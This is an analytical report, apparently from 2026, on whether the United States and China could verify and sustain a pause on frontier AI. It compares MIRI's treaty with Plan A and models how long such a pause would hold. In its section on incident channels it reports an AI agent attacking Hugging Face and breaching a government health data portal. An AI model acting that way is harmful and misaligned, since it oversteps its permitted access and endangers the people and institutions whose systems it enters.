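The two countries could instead share their methods openly, but the leader would then give away its advantage and be worse off if the agreement later collapsed. They could also ban all further development, with no process for approving it later. This requires less disclosure, but Carlsmith expects states to be less willing to join an agreement with no way to resume development. He also wants the time gained to be used for alignment research on real AI systems, which an outright ban could prevent.

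An AI reviewer that released only a verdict might protect the secrets if both sides trusted it. But its job would be harder than checking a compute limit, because it would have to judge whether a safety case was convincing. If it rejected the case, the developer would want reasons, and the rival might want to see them too.

One country or coalition could avoid the problem by imposing limits on its rivals and approving only its own systems. It would not have to show its methods to anyone else, but this would concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears.

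### What verification leaves to politics

Friedman argues that proposals such as Plan A mistake a shared interest for a bargain both sides would want to keep. The United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who gets access to research. Plan A would give Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms could attract China, but they are the ones the United States is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a large American lead might look to China like containment.

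This objection is serious in the race model. With Carlsmith's risks, A has a reason to hold back without a threat of punishment only if the compromise is worth more than about 0.56 to it. Suppose B reasons the same way about its own project. If the two countries valued the future in completely opposite ways, so that a compromise worth 0.56 to one was worth 0.44 to the other, no division could satisfy both. They would need the threat of a response to cheating, which verification could make credible, or negotiators would have to find a compromise that created benefits for both, such as shared medical advances.

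Even when a deal could benefit both sides, each may hold out for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling and argues that governments must be seriously open to a deal before enforcement becomes the main question.

Detection also matters less if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections had to detect 16% of attempts, assuming the monitoring state acted on every detection. If it acted on only half, inspections would have to detect about 32%, which is more than the inspected state could safely allow. The institute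 is generalising about American behaviour, and its claim would not hold in every case, but better sensors cannot ensure that a state will act on the violations it detects.

Someone also has to interpret the evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor chips but barely covers how they would settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until both agree to ban it.

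The stakes in such a dispute would be very high, because Plan A would deliberately leave each country's data centres open to destruction by the other. The critique compares this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect incoming missiles. Dangerous AI research would give no such clear signal, and experts might disagree about whether the research was dangerous. A government might also destroy the other country's data centres for unrelated reasons, perhaps because its own economy depended less on data centres. Friedman adds that sites that are both valuable and vulnerable could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

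One of the plan's creators replied that even a loose agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a better procedure. This is a reasonable defence of making a deal once both countries want one. It is less persuasive as a reason for them to want one, because each would be accepting a definite new danger in return for protection from one it might doubt.

Inspections also give power to whoever controls them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but largely exempts the arsenals of the recognised nuclear powers. India called this discriminatory, refused to join and built its own weapons. An AI treaty designed by the two leading powers could cause similar resentment if other countries had to open their data centres to inspectors but had little say over the rules.

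Citizens could be subject to that power too. The critique of Plan A warns that governments able to inspect most AI use could see much of what people and businesses do. The reply was that the alternatives would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about it. Neither side has shown that a government would follow the privacy rules once it had the equipment to break them.

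### What better tools and new events could change

Technology has sometimes made a politically blocked agreement possible. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on freezing their missile forces. A few years later they reached a similar agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, which let each country watch the other without sending inspectors. SALT I mainly limited launchers such as silos and submarines, which were easier to see from above than the missiles themselves.

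Better seismometers had not brought agreement on the test ban. One likely reason is that seismometers left some tremors unexplained, so states kept arguing about inspectors, whereas satellites removed the need for inspectors on the ground. AI would probably help most where it also removes that need, for example by finding large data centres from public images and trade records. It may help less where each improvement leaves a doubt that only access to secret facilities can remove.

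Cheaper and less intrusive checks can still widen the range of agreements that states would accept. In the example with a 30% security limit, a design that revealed less might raise the limit to 45%, which would be enough for a deal even if secret arming became twice as fast. Daley proposes testing in advance what monitoring systems reveal beyond compliance, including when they are questioned repeatedly and when their answers are combined with other data. He concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown such a system can withstand a hostile state.

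Governments could also start with a smaller agreement. Daley considers an agreement to declare training runs above a certain size, which would give each country warning without limiting capability. Friedman favours steps such as inspecting declared civilian data centres, joint tests for specific dangers, and relaxing export controls in return for compliance. States would have less to lose from these agreements and could withdraw more easily, but the agreements would do less to stop a race. Daley admits that even advance warning may not appeal to a leader who expects a decisive advantage.

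Political will can change faster than equipment. Carlsmith expects governments to find the danger harder to deny if AI begins to transform their economies and evidence of misalignment accumulates. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, to show that countries can make enormous efforts when they see a threat. But the Allies were fighting an enemy, whereas an AI agreement would require rivals to restrain themselves together. The INF Treaty is a closer precedent, though its negotiators had a much less demanding task.

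Carlsmith calls capability restraint an "especially political problem", which he thinks makes it harder to solve with large amounts of AI labour than technical alignment research. This comparison seems right, because AI researchers could test many training methods in parallel, while any number of AI diplomats would still have to negotiate with the same few leaders. In the race model, AI labour could raise the chance of catching a cheater and make a government more confident that its rival is complying. It could do much less to change how that government values a world in which its rival remains powerful.

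AI could still contribute significantly to an agreement. It could devise new ways to verify compliance, and SALT I and the INF Treaty both depended partly on methods that had been unavailable, or that no one had thought of, in earlier talks. AI could also change governments' beliefs by producing convincing evidence of misalignment. A government that raised its estimate of the extinction risk from 10% to 40% could go from rushing to holding back, provided that it trusted the evidence and its rival was holding back too.

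AI labour could also make agreement harder, because the more it increased the value of a lead in AI, the more a government could gain by cheating.

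## How long a pause could hold and what research it would allow

If the United States and China agreed to restrain AI, they would have to decide how long the restraint should last and what research could continue. MIRI's draft treaty would immediately stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow development for about six years before pausing it.

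### MIRI's treaty stops development first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limits in arithmetic operations, the basic steps chips perform when they train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
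| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as safety evaluations and medical technology |
| Above 10²³ in further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the treaty would ban training runs of a size companies had already completed by 2025. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

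Anyone with more computing capacity than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in declared facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval but could hardly complete a banned one.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would get more capability out of each computing operation. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which topics to ban and which to allow under monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

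MIRI wants to stop early because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

In 2025 MIRI thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That view is harder to defend now that OpenAI has announced its "research intern" and Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. An agreement signed today would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models, and MIRI admits that it is unclear how hard those uses would be to monitor.

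A lot of alignment research could continue under the treaty. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. If that chip was an H100, each training run used less than a five-thousandth of the number of operations that would require approval. Methods that make models both safer and more capable would be harder to classify. For example, a technique that helps a model follow complicated instructions might count as banned research. Researchers could also use existing AIs as assistants, but nobody could train much better ones.

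### Plan A slows development, then pauses it

Plan A argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world first stops training new models while the two countries negotiate lasting rules, then resumes at a slower pace. The countries pause again in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

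Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that its first principle is to "buy time". The plan would limit compute growth to one doubling a year, using permits that companies could trade. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would also forbid very rapid advances driven by automated AI research, to keep progress closer to its historical pace.

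MIRI's treaty would forbid publishing banned research, whereas Plan A would require frontier developers to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers could keep their work private. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way to decide what to regulate, and expresses the hope that it will speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make violations easier to detect. Openness would also remove the need for a foreign regulator that both countries trust with secret methods.

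One reason Plan A doesn't pause for longer is that inspectors cannot stop every secret project, and the risk that one succeeds grows with time. If a pause can last only a few years, there is a good case for holding it when AIs can contribute most to alignment research. MIRI's treaty would instead try to stop anyone from building AI that capable. The disagreement is partly about whether people could use such AI safely, which nobody has been able to test.

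Plan A includes a longer pause, Plan S, as an alternative. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a co-author wrote that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

### Gan's agreement clock

A planned pause length is useful only if both countries want to keep to the agreement for that long. Gan uses an economic model to test this for a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, both stop improving their AI when it can automate machine-learning engineering. Plan A's pause comes at a later stage, in 2035.

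The first step is to work out how long the follower would take to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly continued. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so this source of progress fades as it catches up. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the initial ratio of the follower's progress from this learning to its progress from its own research. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13.2%, a follower six months behind catches up in ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which the follower's own research speeds up over time, also gives 12 months, because he chose its inputs to match that figure.

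The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan's main example assumes that restarting takes no time, so the window begins at 12 months.

The next step is to find how much monitoring would deter cheating. On the scale Gan uses for each country's payoff, cooperation is worth 2.5 before monitoring costs, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If monitors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race. Cheating does not pay if

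e^(−*m* × *w*) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1

where *w* is the response window in months, *m* is the average number of times a month that monitors would discover a continuing secret project, and e^(−*m* × *w*) is the chance that they miss it for the whole window. This requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

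Monitoring at that level lowers each country's payoff by 27 × 0.032, or about 0.86. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so both countries are willing to accept that loss.

The window shrinks because companies keep installing chips while AI capability stays fixed. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which doubles a country's research capacity every year. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it takes less time to reach the paused frontier. Monitors then have less time to find it and need a more expensive system.

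| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain left over compared with an open race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to about 6.9 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

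### What would change the date

The cost of monitoring strongly affects how long cooperation would hold. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold at least until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. The model no longer applies after that, because a new secret project could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start.

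Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In his simulation of a three-year pause, this commitment cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. When he applies the same cut to the game's 10% risk under cooperation, cooperation becomes more valuable and holds until month 25.5.

The agreement holds for less time if responses to violations are slow. If the leader needs one month to restart after a violation is discovered, cooperation lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. A long argument about whether an unclear reading proves a violation would also delay the response.

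The agreement is also harder to sustain between countries that are more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap. In that case, no agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring, but one could start at half that cost. If the countries were equally capable, any breakout would put the cheater ahead at once, so the result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If that lead were worth 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation would hold until month 12.4.

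This is a problem for Plan A, which would publish training methods and let several countries reach similar capability. The plan's limit on compute would help. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, and the window still started at 12 months, the date under Gan's formula for equal countries would move from month 12.4 to about month 22, still short of the 60 months the pause is supposed to last.

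MIRI's treaty would allow the United States and China to limit AI chip production. If total compute stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would not shrink.

### How much weight the dates can bear

These dates come from Gan's illustrative calibration and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He also chose the cost of monitoring himself, and it doesn't include the harm of revealing military and commercial secrets, which inspections might do.

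The results depend heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In the game, an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation of the same race the risk is 80%. With the simulated risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding the race is worth less.

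In the model, being overtaken at the frozen frontier also counts as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that secretly overtook the leader would still progress more slowly afterwards, so the leader would restart on schedule and be the first to reach the next milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

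In this model, monitors can deter a breakout with only a 32% chance of discovering it in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to cost about 5.2 units, more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. Even when both countries would do better under an agreement, each will still race if it expects the other to.

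The dates are less convincing than the general mechanism, which is that if chips accumulate during a pause, a country can keep the same visible lead but have less and less time to respond to cheating.

### Better algorithms make secret projects easier

A pause can become easier to break even if nobody makes another chip. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability, so a smaller secret project can reach the frozen frontier. The time this takes is

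the halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ secret project's compute)

where the halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half, and the logarithm gives the number of halvings required. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.32 halvings. At one every 8 months, that takes about 27 months.

An 8-month halving time is close to the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites for past language models. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would reduce the 27 months to about 15.

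| How fast the compute needed falls | Secret project with 10% of the leader's compute | Secret project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| By half every year | 40 months | 80 months |
| By half every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Sixfold every year | 15 months | 31 months |

Longer training or more chips could shorten these times. With an 8-month halving time, a 10% project that trained its model for four times as long as the leader had would need about 11 months of algorithmic progress. If it kept the normal training time but doubled its chips every year, it would need about 16 months.

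Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a discovery of that size, a 10% project would need only about four more months of ordinary progress.

MIRI's treaty restricts research as well as training because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, that compute would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. To remain as strict as it was at the start, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to less than a tenth of one chip. Inspectors would then have to worry about ordinary consumer computers, which MIRI thinks governments may not be able to monitor and should not want to.

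The calculation assumes that progress continues at its earlier pace, but a pause would probably slow it because researchers would have fewer chances to test whether ideas from small experiments also work in large training runs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a pause eliminated that 90%, the 27 months would become about 22 years. If it only halved the pace, they would become 53 months. Nobody has seen a long pause in AI development, so there is little basis for choosing between these figures.

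Plan A would also try to slow algorithmic progress. Another reader argued that the plan should restrict publication, because it has driven most of the field's advances. This reader wanted American and Chinese officials to work in each other's laboratories and keep discoveries from everyone else. Someone replied that both governments would then know about any highly efficient algorithm and could secretly use it. One of the plan's authors added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases.

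Secrecy would probably do more to keep a dangerous algorithm from small groups, but publication would make it harder for one government to gain a lead by hiding a discovery. Publication therefore seems better suited to an agreement that mainly addresses risks from the two governments. Publication becomes much riskier if a small group could build superintelligence with the chips it already has.

### What happens to the chips if the agreement collapses

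Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought whose feedback Kokotajlo discussed on Lawfare's podcast, objects that idle compute makes the collapse of a pause agreement more dangerous. If chips accumulate during the pause and the agreement fails, both countries can use them all at once to race.

In Gan's model, the leader at full speed initially needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause, compute is 64 times as large and the same progress takes 3.6 months, so governments would have much less time to notice a problem and stop.

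They would also know more about safety by then, so a collapse after three years of successful research could still be less dangerous than an immediate race. The objection is strongest if the research has achieved little, or if companies can use the extra chips faster than they can apply its findings.

Plan A tries to make progress reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the compute that countries had added since signing it would be destroyed. Each country might control switches that could disable the other's new chips. Losing this compute would remove much of the extra speed, but both countries would keep any better algorithms they had learned.

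If compute doubled every year from 2029 to 2035, about 98% of the world's AI compute would date from after the agreement. Using the switches would destroy that compute and shut down most of the AI services that companies and governments had come to depend on. The prospect of this might deter both countries from breaking the deal, but it would also give them a strong reason to disable the switches in advance.

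Governments could avoid building up so much compute. A reader of the launch post proposed a variant of Plan A that would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. MIRI notes that if states dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity for a breakout. MIRI chose not to propose this, because it would also give up the benefits of existing AI and because MIRI is optimistic about monitoring.

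### How automated research changes the length of a pause

AI labour could lengthen a pause by making inspections cheaper. In Gan's case of two equal countries, with a 12-month window at the start, halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation from month 12.4 to about month 26. But AI labour could also speed up a secret project. If it also tripled the rate at which each country's research capacity grew, cooperation would again end at month 12.4.

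The balance therefore depends on what the AIs work on. Governments would want them to improve alignment methods and inspection tools without improving the algorithms that make models more capable. This would be hard to enforce, because an agent that studies how a model learns may find a more efficient way to train it. Plan A would publish such a discovery, while MIRI's treaty would require researchers to report it so that governments could contain it. Under either design, inspectors would need to know what AI agents were doing in data centres that trained no new models.

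Successful alignment research could also weaken an agreement. In Gan's example, matched safety research extends the pause because the extra safety is available only while both countries cooperate. If AIs instead found alignment methods that anyone could use, racing would become safer too.

Suppose these methods halved every risk in Gan's game, so that the chance of catastrophe fell from 10% to 5% under cooperation and from 40% to 20% in an open race. Each country's gain from avoiding the race would fall from 1.5 to 1.05, and a breakout would become more tempting. The agreement would need a response window of almost 18 months, but the window is 12 months at the start, so neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter the other. They would race and face a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of the 5% under cooperation.

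## How likely an international regime is

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both require the United States and China to limit AI development and let each other verify those limits. By late November 2026, the two governments had only held one round of talks about AI, planned another, and promised to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What the two countries would do | What each would have to reveal |
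|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does | Chosen facts about its own accidents |
| Shared testing standards | Agree on tests that developers run before releasing a model | Test methods, and perhaps results |
| Accounting for chips | Declare where AI chips are and let the other side check | The number and location of chips, including some that armies use |
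| Verified limits on training | Cap training runs and let inspectors check | What the chips are doing |
| Verified halt | Stop raising frontier capability and show that nobody is continuing in secret | All of the above, plus access to suspicious sites and some research |

The last three outcomes build on one another. States could hardly verify limits on training without knowing where most of the chips are, and a halt is the strictest limit, so a verified halt cannot be more likely than chip accounting. The first two outcomes depend less on each other, since the two countries could run an incident channel for years without agreeing on any test.

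### The September agreement

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of AI talks in the United States in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. That night, the White House published a fact sheet with two results on AI: a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents.

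The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two results, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two texts differ most clearly in what they call the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text calls them the "China-US AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human experts.

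The White House didn't explain which incidents would be serious enough for the new US-China AI safety channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement was one page long and contained few details, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

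The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing wanted a global system centred on the United Nations and was ready to keep talking to the United States directly (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). A deal between the two countries therefore looks more achievable than one negotiated through the UN.

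### The November meetings

American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called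 on the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The understanding may be sincere, but each government risks little by agreeing to it, because an outsider can rarely tell whether an officer or a program made a military decision.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Two months earlier, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) had described officials holding talks while Trump publicly rejected the idea.

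The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the official dialogue. UDN reported that the two sides had scheduled the next round for the 27th, close to the end of the period they had set themselves. That round had not yet taken place on 24 November, when the Chinese magazine Caixin published an essay on what the two sides should discuss. By then, the follow-up to the September agreement had produced a date and two spoken commitments, but no text that either side could hold the other to.

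### An incident channel

The incident channel is by far the most likely of the five outcomes, because both governments have already promised it and it would reveal little. It is less certain that the channel would work in a crisis.

The United States and China first have to define an incident. In a VOA article, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an autonomous AI agent getting unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's records but damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger, but perhaps not under a definition limited to serious harm.

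In 2026, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and, according to Australia, also breached an Australian government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. Sharing the agent's logs might help, but a rival could also learn from them how the company builds its agents.

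A government can report only what it knows. Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff who could judge a report quickly.

Governments can also stop answering hotlines. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A hotline for AI could fail in the same way during a crisis, when it is most needed.

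The channel would let each government compare what the other admits with what it learns from companies and intelligence agencies, though the channel would not verify anything by itself. Several years of accurate reports would be modest evidence that a government tells the truth about AI even when doing so is embarrassing.

### Shared tests and the bodies that could write them

Before the November dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In the Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that they discuss a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system.

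An exchange of practices is likely. Agreeing on a common test that both governments publish and expect their companies to use is harder, and letting the other side confirm the results is harder still. Without that confirmation, each country would test its own models in private and announce that they had passed. Some tests are also awkward to share. For example, a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one.

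National AI institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, could do much of the technical work. An international network has linked such institutes since November 2024, and its members have tested models together. China was not a founding member. The institutes can examine models that developers give them, but they have no right to enter a foreign data centre or count its chips.

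The United Nations has a much wider membership but even less ability to check what AI developers are doing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess published evidence about AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments. Neither covers military AI or can demand a company's records or inspect a site.

The panel could still influence an agreement by changing governments' views of how dangerous a race would be. Beijing might give more weight to a warning from scientists of many countries than to one from Washington. The panel is less likely to change minds in Washington because the American government is hostile to global governance.

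### Accounting for chips

Both countries currently have competitive reasons to know where AI chips are. The American rule of 16 November increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. American investigators are also looking into possible chip smuggling. To enforce such rules, a government has to track its exports more closely, which may produce some of the records a treaty would need even if there is no treaty.

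Those records would be lopsided, because the United States would learn more about Chinese chips while China would get no comparable information about American data centres. A treaty would require access in both directions. China might also see the tracking system as a tool for containing it, because the system began as an export control.

The restrictions may also make chips harder to count later. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Proposals for a chip registry depend on a few companies making nearly all the important parts. If China succeeds in building a separate supply chain, inspectors will need access to Chinese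 factories as well.

Trump seems unworried by this. On his return from Asia, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, although he acknowledged that China would then make its own.

### The pressure for limits on training

Employees of frontier AI developers have pressed for stronger measures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would create serious risks.

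The Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, examined the letter in an August 2026 report. It found empirical support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly, but less evidence about how much automation will accelerate AI capability or how dangerous that would be. It also noted that the letter contained no specific justification for its claims and was general enough to cover many policies.

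Some AI company leaders have also suggested they would support managing the pace of development. IFP's list includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind. Their statements are significant because much of the burden would fall on their companies. But such statements are easy to make while no government is offering a binding deal, and a company gives up less if it expects its rivals to be slowed too.

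A few politicians want more. In November, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are.

Support for "pacing" does not necessarily mean support for a treaty. In IFP's version, officials would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research or new uses for existing AI. AI capability might still improve much faster than it does today, and someone could support this proposal while opposing both MIRI's treaty and Plan A.

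### The resistance to limits

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". His opposition to global regulation is consistent with his offer of joint guardrails if he means a few rules that he and Xi set themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres.

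His administration has also preferred voluntary commitments at home. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Mediafax article citing Reuters, reports that they later agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, including controls that stop models from accessing computer systems unexpectedly. An independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance by the same date.

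Outside auditors could produce records that a later treaty would need. But the accord is not legally enforceable and covers no Chinese company. A government would find it hard to assure a rival that its developers will follow a limit if it cannot compel them to.

Competition also limits what diplomats can offer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Chan sees one advantage in the American lead, because Trump's confidence makes him more willing to allow talks. But in Carlsmith's race model, a confident leader also has the least to gain from a treaty, so that confidence can make limits unattractive.

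Bessent said that the understanding about military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### How much the forecasts say

Analysts mostly agree that narrow cooperation on AI is more likely than a sweeping agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation. In November, The Straits Times quoted Chan as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Judging by its title, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI. Don't count them out either* (2026) also treats a slowdown as unlikely but possible.

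These judgements are informative but too vague to score for accuracy. Chan's "very, very unlikely" might mean 1% or 10%, and "the foreseeable future" has no end date. A useful forecast would have to specify the parties, what they would limit, the deadline and what counts as verification. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that the United States and China will have a signed agreement in force by the end of 2028 that caps training runs and lets each side inspect the other's data centres.

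The following figures are rough judgements about that date, with no model or track record behind them.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Rough chance |
|---|---|
| An incident channel with named contacts that both governments have tested or used | 70% |
| A testing standard for frontier models that both governments have published | 25% |
| Two-way accounting for most AI chips in both countries | 5% |
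| Verified limits on training, including a halt | 3% |
| A verified halt | 1% |

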